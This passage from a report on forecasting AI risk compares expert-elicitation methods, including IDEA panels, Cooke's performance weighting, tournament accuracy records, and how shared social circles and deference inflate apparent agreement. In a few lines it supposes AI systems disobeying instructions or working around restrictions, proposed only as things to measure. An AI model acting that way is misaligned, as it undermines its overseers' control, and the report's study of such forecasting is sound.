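|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | New criminals could start without joining an established group | Getting into a criminal network takes money and reputation as well as skill |
| Attempts per attacker | AI could speed up the most time-consuming technical work | Criminals may not want the attention that more attacks would bring |
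| Chance that the victim pays | AI could help criminals to be more persuasive, especially in a foreign language | Payment often depends on company policy, and an AI that is good at coding may be a poor negotiator |
| Size of the payment | AI could find new ways to put pressure on victims | Criminals already base their demands on what a company can afford |

Many of these disagreements are about criminals and companies, so better knowledge of AI wouldn't resolve them. The main exception is the disagreement over whether AI that excels at coding will also be good at negotiating, which tests of AI systems could help to resolve. This disagreement helped make the chance of payment one of the most disputed probabilities.

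### From separate estimates to a total

To calculate the total risk, the researchers ran a simulation that repeatedly picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's answers, and combined the values. This preserves disagreement better than averaging the experts' answers for each factor first. Suppose Olga, an invented expert, thinks AI will double both the number of attacks and the damage from each, while Pavel expects it to change neither. Picking one expert for all the factors gives a fourfold increase half the time and no increase the other half. Picking an expert separately for each factor would give a twofold increase half the time, which neither expects.

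When someone multiplies many estimates, small differences can become large ones. If one expert's estimate for each of ten multiplied factors is 25% higher than another's, the first expert's total will be over nine times as high. No single factor would explain much of that difference. In the ransomware model, the experts' average total was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results, because a minority of very high results pulled it up.

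A total can also be wrong even if every estimate in it is reasonable. The models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't improve their protection in response, and they treat each step of an attack as a complete success or a complete failure. They can't include kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. Murray and colleagues don't recommend using the exact numbers for decisions, and they say that covering more of the world's cyber risk accurately would take many more models. As with a chain of probabilities, asking each expert to estimate the total directly would be an easy way to check for omissions and mistakes.

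For the other eight models, the researchers had no human estimates of AI's effects and used five simulated experts instead, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the ransomware model, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts varied less than the human ones and gave much lower totals, sometimes less than a tenth as large. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, explains that simulated experts are appealing because human experts are expensive and few people know enough about both AI and the risk in question. Some of the workshop's participants worried that the approach is new and lacks evidence. Because simulated experts vary less, they are also a poor guide to human disagreement, as are simulated Delphi panels.

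Nine people may be enough for a good average, since Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that groups improve little beyond 6 to 12 members. But a panel needs to be larger to show the full range of opinion. If one expert in ten held a view, a random panel of nine would have a 39% chance of missing it. This panel also wasn't random, because the researchers approached 43 people who had a track record in cybersecurity or had joined similar studies, and used the nine who accepted.

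### Which parts can IDEA separate?

IDEA works best on narrow questions that start from a stated condition. The cyber studies specified what the AI can do, which removed most disagreement about timing. The December model also divided magnitude into the number of attacks, their chance of success and the damage they cause. Two experts who both expect AI to triple the losses from ransomware could find that one expects more attacks while the other expects costlier ones.

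The cyber studies measured only harm, as did the Delphi study of 272 experts, so they provide little evidence about valence. Hemming and colleagues restrict IDEA to questions of fact. Within that limit, it could collect forecasts of AI's benefits and harms, but deciding how much weight each deserves would need a different method. Some researchers use IDEA more loosely. In *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, 33 participants collected and scored issues that they considered novel, plausible and high-impact. Scores like these can help set priorities, but two people could give an issue the same score for different reasons.

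Long-run control would be harder still. Murray, Barrett and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control as well as cyberattacks, but they have tested it mostly on cyberattacks, and they don't claim it suits risks that build up gradually through society, such as disruption to jobs. Cybersecurity experts have past attacks to study and an established list of steps to estimate. Nobody has a comparable record of people permanently losing control of AI, and experts who see AI as a tool may reject the steps proposed by those who see it as an agent. IDEA could still help with smaller questions about control, such as how likely a company's staff are to notice within a day that an AI system has disobeyed an instruction. Experts who agreed on the answer could still disagree about whether it would hold for an AI system much more capable than the staff.

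## Should forecasters with better records count for more?

IDEA panels usually count every expert equally. The classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s, gives more weight to experts who do better on calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Analysts have used it to study nuclear safety, food poisoning and volcanic eruptions. The search for superforecasters follows similar reasoning. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, note that selecting superforecasters effectively gave zero weight to the other 98% of participants in the project that found them.

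### From answers to weights

For each quantity, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. The truth should have a 5% chance of falling below the first number, a 50% chance of falling below the second (the median) and a 95% chance of falling below the third. These numbers divide the possible values into four bands, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain how an analyst turns the answers into two scores. The first, statistical accuracy, compares the expected shares, $p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$, with $s$, the shares of true values that actually fell in each band. The comparison uses relative information, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence behind VOI:

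$$I(s,p)=\sum_{k=1}^{4}s_k\ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}.$$

This is zero if the shares match exactly, and it grows as they move apart. Luck alone will cause some mismatch. If an expert's percentiles are right and the $M$ questions are independent, $2M\,I(s,p)$ roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for the size of chance mismatches across four bands. The score is the probability that luck would produce a mismatch at least as large as the expert's:

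$$C = P\big(\chi^2_3 \ge 2M\,I(s,p)\big).$$

Analysts often treat a score below 0.05 as a sign of poor calibration.

An expert could do fairly well on this measure by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The second score, information, therefore rewards concentrated forecasts:

$$\mathrm{Inf}=\sum_{k=1}^{4}p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}.$$

Here $r_k$ is the share of the plausible range that band $k$ covers. The analyst usually sets this range by taking the panel's lowest and highest answers and adding a 10% margin at each end. An expert's information score is the average over all the questions.

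The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, as long as statistical accuracy reaches a cut-off $\alpha$:

$$w_i \propto C_i \times \mathrm{Inf}_i \ \text{ if } C_i \ge \alpha, \quad\text{and}\quad w_i = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The analyst can try several cut-offs and keep the one whose combined forecast scores best on the calibration questions. The combined forecast is a weighted average of the experts' whole probability distributions, which avoids the false precision of averaging the ends of their ranges.

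### An example with ten questions

Quentin and Rosa, two more invented experts, answer ten calibration questions about percentages, giving three numbers for each. Quentin's are typically spaced like 30, 50 and 70, and Rosa's like 40, 50 and 60. Her ranges are half as wide as his, which makes them about twice as informative.

| | True values in each band | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
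|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5, 4.5, 4.5, 0.5 | | | | |
| Quentin | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 99.5% |
| Rosa | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 1.15 | 0.0021 | 0.5% |

For Quentin,

$$2M\,I(s,p) = 20\left[0.2\ln\frac{0.1}{0.05}+0.8\ln\frac{0.4}{0.45}\right]=0.89,$$

and luck would produce a mismatch at least that large 83% of the time. No one can score higher on ten questions, because half a true value can't fall in a band. For Rosa the same calculation gives 15.0, which luck would reach less than twice in 1,000 attempts. Her ranges missed the truth six times, when they should have missed it about once.

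Rosa has twice Quentin's information score, but his statistical accuracy is about 460 times hers, so he gets nearly all the weight. A cut-off of 0.05 for statistical accuracy would give her no weight.

Two slightly better answers would have raised Rosa's weight to 20%. If one of the true values below her ranges and one of those above them had fallen just inside instead, her counts would have been 2, 3, 3 and 2, and her statistical accuracy would have risen to 0.10.

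Even differences that mean very little can affect the weights. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave the same answers to ten questions, except that one expert's medians were exactly right on four of them. The scoring rules place an exact hit in the second band, so the expert with the better guesses had counts of 1, 6, 2 and 1 across the four bands and scored 0.39, while the other scored 0.83. Hanea and Nane consider both experts well calibrated and advise against treating the gap as meaningful. But if their information scores were similar, the expert with the worse guesses would get about twice the weight.

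### Do the weights improve forecasts?

The first argument for giving more weight to forecasters with better records is that many experts perform badly. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) examined 49 studies carried out since 2006 and found that about three-quarters of the 530 experts had statistical accuracy below 0.05.

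Analysts can rarely check the forecasts they care about most, since they turn to experts when the data don't exist. Colson and Cooke used calibration questions instead. In each of 33 studies, they set the weights using about 80% of the questions, tested the combined forecast on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of at least 26 wins would be one in 1,000. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to all 49 studies, including the original 33, and performance weights beat equal weights in 42.

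The winning method was the one with the higher product of statistical accuracy and information, which the classical model is designed to increase. Performance weighting gained its advantage from information. On the held-back questions in the 49 studies, statistical accuracy averaged 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. (A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5.) Performance weighting therefore made forecasts sharper but slightly less well calibrated. That is worthwhile for an engineer choosing the height of a flood wall, but less helpful to someone who wants to know how widely opinion varies.

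Cooke and colleagues also compared single best estimates. Averaging the experts' medians typically gave errors 1.65 times as large as using the median of the performance-weighted distribution, and 1.46 times as large as using the median of the equally weighted distribution. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining whole distributions, and less from weighting experts by performance. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true figure was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, while the medians of both combined distributions were close to 200.

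Performance weighting doesn't always help. In a study labelled San Diego, performance weights did better than equal weights on the questions used to set them, but worse on held-back questions, no matter how many Colson and Cooke held back.

### What critics dispute

Robert Clemen was the first to check whether the weights worked on new questions. He removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and tested them on the one he had removed. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Two later analyses used the same test on more studies, and only one found a significant advantage.

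Colson and Cooke reply that this test is biased against weighting, because removing a question that an expert got wrong raises that expert's weight in the forecast for that question. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads, another gives it 20%, and heads and tails come up equally often. The two experts deserve equal weight. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail a 32% chance instead of 50%. The argument is sound, although it would be more convincing from someone other than the method's developer.

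Another criticism is that the weights are unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues tried all 560 ways of setting the weights from 13 of the questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of them ranged from having none of the weight to having all of it. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests support the general method but not any particular set of weights. *Cooke's Classical Model* (de Nooy 2025) removed experts and questions from 49 studies and found that the combined forecasts' scores were more stable in studies with more experts. More questions made only some kinds of weighting more stable.

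With ten questions, the chi-squared curve is also a poor approximation. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten calibration questions, while Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15.

Cooke and colleagues tested whether the scores measure lasting skill, which some critics doubt because an expert might do badly through tiredness or an unlucky choice of questions. For each question in a study, they randomly reassigned the panel's answers to create a panel of artificial experts, and they repeated this 1,000 times. If no expert were consistently better than another, the real panel's scores should look like those of the shuffled panels. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real experts' average statistical accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffles, while chance alone would produce two or three such studies. They estimate that chance could explain the differences between experts in about a fifth of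 the studies.

This is strong evidence that some people answer consistently better than others within a study. But each expert usually answered all the questions within a short period, so someone who was tired throughout would also look consistently worse. To show that skill lasts, researchers would have to test the same people again months later, preferably on a different kind of question.

### Adding the weights to IDEA

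*Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) applied the classical model to the final answers to 13 questions from the IDEA test about the Great Barrier Reef. The researchers first converted each person's range to 90% confidence and treated the best guess as the median. Only 23 of the 58 people had statistical accuracy above 0.05.

They then compared several ways of combining each group's answers. These are the median results for the eight groups:

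| Method | Statistical accuracy | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the ends of the ranges, as IDEA usually does | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| Averaging whole distributions with equal weights | 0.36 | 1.14 |
| Averaging whole distributions with performance weights and the best cut-off | 0.36 | 1.56–1.68 |

The performance weights made forecasts more informative without making them less accurate. Much of the problem with IDEA's usual average disappeared when Hemming and colleagues combined whole distributions, which requires no calibration questions. They tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them, so the table probably makes performance weighting look better than it is. They also stress that performance weighting won't improve every study.

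They also found it hard to write questions that monitoring data would answer within three to six months, even though scientists monitor the Great Barrier Reef closely. Questions about counts were a problem too, because the true answer was sometimes zero and the method assumes a continuous scale.

### What would serve as calibration questions for AI?

Hanea and Nane prefer questions from the same field as the forecasts of interest, in the same format, about events that haven't happened yet. If these aren't available, analysts can use unpublished data about the past or predictions in a neighbouring field. Old data from a neighbouring field are a last resort. Here are some possibilities for AI, invented for illustration:

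| Part | Calibration question for the next two years | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | How long a software task will the best model complete with 80% success? | When AI will match people at every task |
| Magnitude | What share of work hours will AI assist? | The effects of far more capable AI |
| Controllability | In what share of a company's tests will its new model work around a restriction? | Whether people could stop a system much more capable than they are |
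| Valence | What share of adults will tell a poll that AI has improved their lives? | How much weight different benefits and harms deserve |

The questions on timing are closest to the forecasts people care about, because they concern earlier points on a path that might lead to AGI. Even so, a forecaster could be right about the next two years and wrong about what happens after methods change. Sarma and colleagues recommend holding regular tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away and recording how accurate each type of forecaster is.

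LEAP forecasters already give suitable answers, in the form of 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Each of the four bands they define should contain a quarter of the true values, so an analyst could replace $p$ with $(0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)$. Forecasts of yes-or-no events are a bigger problem because, as Hanea and Nane explain, the version of the model for such events has rarely been used and needs many more calibration questions. Many of the most disputed AI forecasts, including the chance of losing control, are of this type.

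The scoring also assumes that the questions are independent, and questions about AI often aren't. A new training method can raise scores on ten benchmarks at once. If the ten true values always landed in the same band, a perfectly calibrated expert would score 0.001 when it was a middle band and practically zero when it was an outer one. Ten such questions provide little more evidence than one. An analyst would need to mix benchmarks with questions about prices, laws, accidents and adoption, which makes it harder to keep every question close to the forecast of interest.

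### The 2022 tournament

The longest record that covers both AI progress and long-run risk comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. The experts came from several fields, and about 30 specialised in AI.

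| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |

These answers can't be scored until 2100, so the institute rewarded people for predicting what the other forecasters would say. Those who did this best also gave lower risks. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%, compared with 12% for all the AI experts. Superforecasters predicted the experts' views about as well as the experts did. Their advantage came from predicting the views of other superforecasters, whom they may have known better. Skill at predicting opinions is therefore a weak substitute for a record of accurate forecasts.

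By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute published a short account of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, and a full analysis, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The short account reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than choosing the better of superforecasters and experts would have.

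The groups did differ on AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

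Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters underestimated it by more. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and there the experts' forecasts were less accurate. For example, the median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts seem to have expected faster progress in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen. Which group looks more accurate therefore depends partly on the mix of questions.

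According to Sarma and colleagues, a group of superforecasters also underestimated AI progress the most in an earlier experiment by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, which covered benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated. Machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters kept underestimating progress. Weighting forecasters by their first-year accuracy would have given the researchers too little weight in the second year.

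### Does accuracy go with a view of long-run risk?

In the tournament, the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their forecasts of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Weighting forecasters by their overall accuracy would therefore have changed the panel's view of risk very little. If the most accurate forecasters had all been worried about AI, or all relaxed, that would have been some reason to lean towards their view.

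The 38 questions behind this result may not reveal much about who understands AI, because many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend. The result also shows only how accuracy on these questions correlates with people's views. Nobody can yet measure whether it correlates with their long-run accuracy.

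Weighting forecasters by their record on the four AI questions would favour the experts, who gave higher risk forecasts, while weighting them by how well they predicted other people's opinions would favour people who gave lower ones. An analyst who chose between these records after seeing the results could push the panel's estimate in either direction, so analysts should choose the record beforehand.

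A larger group produced a similar result for timelines. Epoch AI, working with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, reviewed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Half of the forecasters expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that these machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
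|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Their benchmark forecasts were mostly good, but that didn't ensure that they were right about AI's effects. They badly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating from "medium" to "high" for the risk that its models could help people make weapons of mass destruction, which it did.

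Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than the rest. The two groups were about equally accurate. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still have long timelines if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards human-level AI. Scoring benchmark forecasts can't settle that kind of disagreement, since both sides might predict the same scores.

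### How weighting can hide disagreement

Suppose Quentin expects AI to add one percentage point to annual economic growth in the 2040s and Rosa expects it to add nine. If $w$ is one person's weight and $d$ is the distance between their forecasts, their disagreement contributes $w(1-w)d^2$ to the variance of the combined forecast. With equal weights, that is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 8^2 = 16$. With the weights from their ten calibration questions, it is 0.29. Their forecasts are the same in both cases, but anyone who divided the variance as Karger and colleagues did would find almost no disagreement in the second.

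Real studies can lose just as much. In 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, one version of the performance-weighted forecast matched a single expert's. Hanea and Nane argue that experts given no weight still contribute, because their answers help set the range of plausible values and often overlap with those of the weighted experts. That may be enough for someone who wants one good forecast, but it doesn't help explain why the experts disagree.

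Rosa also lost her weight because she was overconfident, which has little to do with her reasons for expecting rapid growth. She may know something about automation that Quentin doesn't and still give ranges that are too narrow. An analyst could publish everyone's forecasts first, divide the disagreement using equal weights, and then report the performance-weighted forecast separately. If the equal-weight and performance-weighted versions differed a lot, the analyst would next check whether the forecasters with reduced weights shared an argument as well as a habit of overconfidence.

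### Why a good record on timing isn't enough

If Quentin had correctly predicted AI milestones for ten years, we would have good reason to trust his next few dates, but much less reason to trust his view on whether engineers can correct a system more capable than they are. Hanea and Nane warn that skill may not carry over even between different kinds of forecast about the same subject. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how those quantities were related. Experts need both skills to estimate a chain of conditional probabilities.

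A later survey of the tournament's participants gives some idea of how much disagreement would remain if people agreed about when AGI will arrive. Participants forecast the chance of extinction by 2100, assuming AGI arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The assumption reduced the ratio between the groups from about nine to six, but widened the gap from about 1.8 percentage points to 5. The exact figures are uncertain because the survey defined extinction less precisely than the tournament and only 23 experts answered these questions. Still, much of the disagreement seems to be about what would happen after AGI arrived, and a record of predicting benchmarks doesn't test that.

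Separate weights for each part would be fairer than a single set, because the same expert could then count for a lot on timing and little on adoption. But with 15 calibration questions for each of the four parts, every expert would have to answer 60 before reaching the main questions.

On questions of valence, we can use the method to score people's forecasts but not their values. Someone who perfectly predicted levels of loneliness among people with AI companions would still have no special authority on whether comfort from a machine is worth having.

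## Does agreement about the size of AI's effects come from shared evidence or shared social circles?

The average expert in LEAP sees a 70% chance that, by 2040, AI will matter at least as much as electricity. Agreement among hundreds of people would be strong evidence if they had studied the question separately, but much weaker evidence if most of them had taken their view from the same few colleagues or reports.

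Nobody has measured how much of the agreement about the size of AI's effects comes from shared evidence and how much from shared social circles. Researchers have shown that many people who work on AI risk share forums, funders and favourite forecasters, but they haven't shown how much this changes those people's forecasts.

### How many independent witnesses is a panel worth?

An expert's error is the gap between their forecast and the truth. Suppose that each of $n$ experts has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two experts have correlation $r$. The error of the panel's average then has variance

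$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(n-1)r].$$

If the errors were independent, $r$ would be zero and the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. The panel is therefore worth as much as a smaller number of independent experts:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

For the 272 experts in the Delphi study of AI risks, a correlation of 0.1 would give 272 divided by 28.1, or about 10.

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts are worth | 272 experts are worth | The most any panel can be worth |
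|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 272 | No limit |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 73 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

A correlation of 0.1 between experts' errors is weak, since one expert's error would explain only 1% of the variation in another's. But averaging over more experts doesn't remove the error they share. If each expert's error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the error in the average of 272 experts has a standard deviation of 0.6 points when their errors are independent and 3.2 points when the correlation is 0.1. Adding another thousand experts would barely reduce the 3.2 points.

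Nobody knows $r$ for forecasts of AI's long-run effects, because we can't calculate the forecasts' errors until we know the outcomes. We can't estimate it from the spread of the panel's answers either, since an error that everyone shares shifts every answer by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged.

Even if we knew $r$, we wouldn't know why the errors were correlated. If every expert relied on METR's measurements of AI systems and those measurements were too high, all the forecasts would be too high, even if none of the experts had ever met. The cause matters because an outsider can examine shared evidence and trust the agreement as much as the evidence warrants, but may find very little to examine if the experts copied each other.

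### How people can agree without sharing evidence

People can copy each other for sensible reasons. Suppose forecasters announce, one at a time, whether AI's effects will be large or modest. Each has some private evidence, which points to the right answer two times out of three. Samir goes first and says "large", and Tess, whose evidence agrees, says the same. Uma's evidence points to "modest", but she can work out that two people had evidence for "large", so she says "large" too. Everyone after her is in the same position, so they also say "large" whatever their own evidence suggests, and the others can't learn from that evidence.

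In what economists call an information cascade, people follow earlier opinions regardless of their own evidence. Suppose people give their opinions in turn, and each person's independent evidence is right two times in three. If the first two agree, everyone after them has reason to follow. If they disagree, their opinions cancel out, and the third person has only their own evidence to go on. A cascade therefore forms sooner or later, and it will be wrong one time in five. If 100 people instead voted on their own evidence alone, the majority would be wrong less than one time in 1,000. Real forecasters don't speak in a fixed order, and they usually give reasons, which makes a complete cascade less likely.

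It is also easy to count one person's evidence several times. Suppose you start with no view on whether AGI will arrive by 2040, and three colleagues each tell you that the odds are 2 to 1 in favour. If each had separate evidence, multiplying the odds gives 8 to 1, or 89%. If all three took their odds from the same report, the odds stay at 2 to 1, or 67%. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a forum post from 2022, raises the suspicion that people were often treating each other's dates as independent when all of them came from "the same (e.g.) ten people".

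A follow-up survey, *Deference on AI timelines*, asked respondents whose views on timelines they relied on most. The 91 respondents were users of two forums popular with people worried about AI. Their most common answers were their own independent view and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, each given at least twice as often as anyone else. The organisers grouped Cotra with Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano because they thought the three forecasters' views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. Counting the three as separate sources would exaggerate the evidence.

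Anyone could take the survey, so it can't show how common deference is. It also left respondents to decide what counted as their own view. The original poster thinks that accepting a persuasive argument isn't deference. A commenter replied that people may believe they are weighing technical reasons when they are really trusting the person who gave those reasons, and that they may never hear the counterarguments.

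Experiments suggest that whether a group becomes more accurate by sharing opinions depends on who influences whom. In a study published in 2011, Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues at ETH Zurich asked 144 students factual questions, several times each, and let some of them see other students' answers. Those students' estimates moved closer together and their confidence rose, but the groups became no more accurate. In 2017 Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reported that the average estimates of online groups improved when everyone saw the answers of equally many others, because people whose first answers were accurate tended to change them least. When everyone saw the answer of the same one person, the group moved towards that answer, whether or not it was closer to the truth. A field in which many people follow a few well-known forecasters looks more like this last arrangement.

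### Who belongs to the circle?

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe people working on catastrophic risks from AI as one "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Many of the community's ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Ahmed and colleagues say four activities hold the community together: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They imagine a student who joins a university group, reads its recommended books and forums, takes its career advice, and ends up building language models at a technology company.

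People in this community also share funders. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, gave grants to many of the community's organisations and projects. A shared funder can produce agreement without pressuring anyone, by paying for more work from people who already hold a certain view.

Ahmed and colleagues describe one community and chose not to study others in depth, such as researchers concerned with AI's present-day harms. Their account makes social influence plausible, but it doesn't show that members of this community copy each other more than members of other fields do, such as labour economists. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers in this community, by building their own intellectual world outside universities, left behind academia's drawbacks and perhaps some of its strengths. One such strength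 might be criticism from people who don't share the field's assumptions.

Selection alone can produce a great deal of agreement, even if no researcher influences another's views. Suppose 100 of 1,000 researchers expect AI's effects to be enormous. Half of those 100 go to work on AI safety, as do 2% of the other 900. The new field then has 68 people, and 74% of them expect enormous effects, compared with 10% of all the researchers.

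*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* shows how hard such results are to interpret. Its 59 respondents, attending an invitation-only summit on existential risk in 2026, gave the year by which they saw an even chance that AI could do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median was 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the middle half of the dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120, by one commenter's reading of a graph. Full automation is a harder test and the surveys were more than two years apart, but the commenter thought most of the difference came from who was surveyed.

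Another commenter objected to how the summit produced its consensus. The organisers invited people partly for their views, asked them to read memos by prominent members of the group, polled them, and then reported that leaders agreed. Several popular memos argued for more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for this. An organiser replied that attendees had soon determined by vote which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. If the survey recorded when each person responded, comparing early and late answers would help settle the argument.

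The same 59 people disagreed widely about risk. Their estimates of the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, and the middle half fell between 14% and 50%. Belonging to the same circle evidently doesn't make people agree about everything. They may share more evidence about dates than about risk, or they may compare their date estimates with each other more often.

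### When colleagues' opinions are a crux

For the Forecasting Research Institute's project with worried and sceptical forecasters, Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants partly through contacts and partly for their views. They wanted 11 people on each side. They found the sceptics among participants in their own 2022 tournament, choosing those who had put the risk of extinction below 1% and had explained their reasoning well. Nine of the 11 were superforecasters. For the worried group, they started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. They expected everyone in this group to put the risk above 10%.

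This was a reasonable way to get two articulate sides, but agreement within either group is therefore not evidence of anything. The preparation also drew on a small circle. The sceptics' reading included a series of essays by Karnofsky and other material that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended.

After eight weeks, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own members would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people may defer to those they respect, or may reason that trusted colleagues would change their minds only in response to surprising new information. They think the second explanation is more likely but leave it to future work to distinguish the two.

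An extra question could do this. Nils, the invented sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.12%, might say his forecast would rise to 2% if most of his fellow sceptics became worried by 2030. An interviewer could then ask what his forecast would be if he had read everything that persuaded them and found it unconvincing. If he went back to 0.12%, that would mean he had been treating their change of mind as a sign of new evidence, whereas if he stayed at 2%, he would be relying on their judgment over his own. That could be sensible, because several careful people who have read the same evidence may have noticed something he missed.

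Relying on colleagues, for whatever reason, could slow a group's response to new evidence. If each sceptic is waiting for the others to worry, evidence that would persuade all of them may have little visible effect until one of them changes their mind. The same applies to worried people who are waiting for each other to relax.

### Two panels of economists

If agreement depends on a particular group of people, it should weaken when researchers recruit a second group. Economists provide a partial test, because Karger's team and LEAP recruited separate panels of them and asked both panels about the same three scenarios for AI in 2030.

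| Median economist's forecast | Karger's survey (69 economists) | LEAP (54 economists) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of slow progress | 40% | 25% |
| Probability of rapid progress | 10% | 20% |
| Annual growth to 2030, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Annual growth in the late 2040s, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Labour force participation in 2050, if progress is rapid | 55% | 55% |
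| Wealth held by the richest 10% in 2050, if progress is rapid | 80% | 80% |

The panels gave very similar forecasts of what rapid AI progress would do, although LEAP's economists thought such progress twice as likely. Economists' agreement about AI's effects therefore doesn't seem to depend on who joined one panel. Their estimates of how likely rapid progress is depend much more on which economists answer, or on when and how they are asked.

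LEAP's economists specialise in AI, while Karger's panel also included experts on growth and some well-known economists. Specialists may know more about what AI can do, or may have chosen the subject because they already expected a lot from it. LEAP's economists answered later, between 9 February and 2 March 2026, when Karger's five-month survey was nearly over. Superforecasters' median probability of rapid progress was also higher in LEAP, at 15% compared with 10%, so the later date or LEAP's shorter questionnaire could explain part of the gap between the two groups of economists. The public's median was nearly the same, at 19% in Karger's survey and 20% in LEAP.

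The panels aren't independent as the formula requires, either. The Forecasting Research Institute was behind both, and all the economists learned from mostly the same textbooks and growth statistics. If their errors correlate at 0.1, the first 69 economists provide as much information as 8.8 independent ones, and adding LEAP's 54 raises this only to 9.3. A second panel is a good way to catch a fluke in recruitment, but it is unlikely to catch a mistake that the whole profession shares.

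### The case for shared evidence

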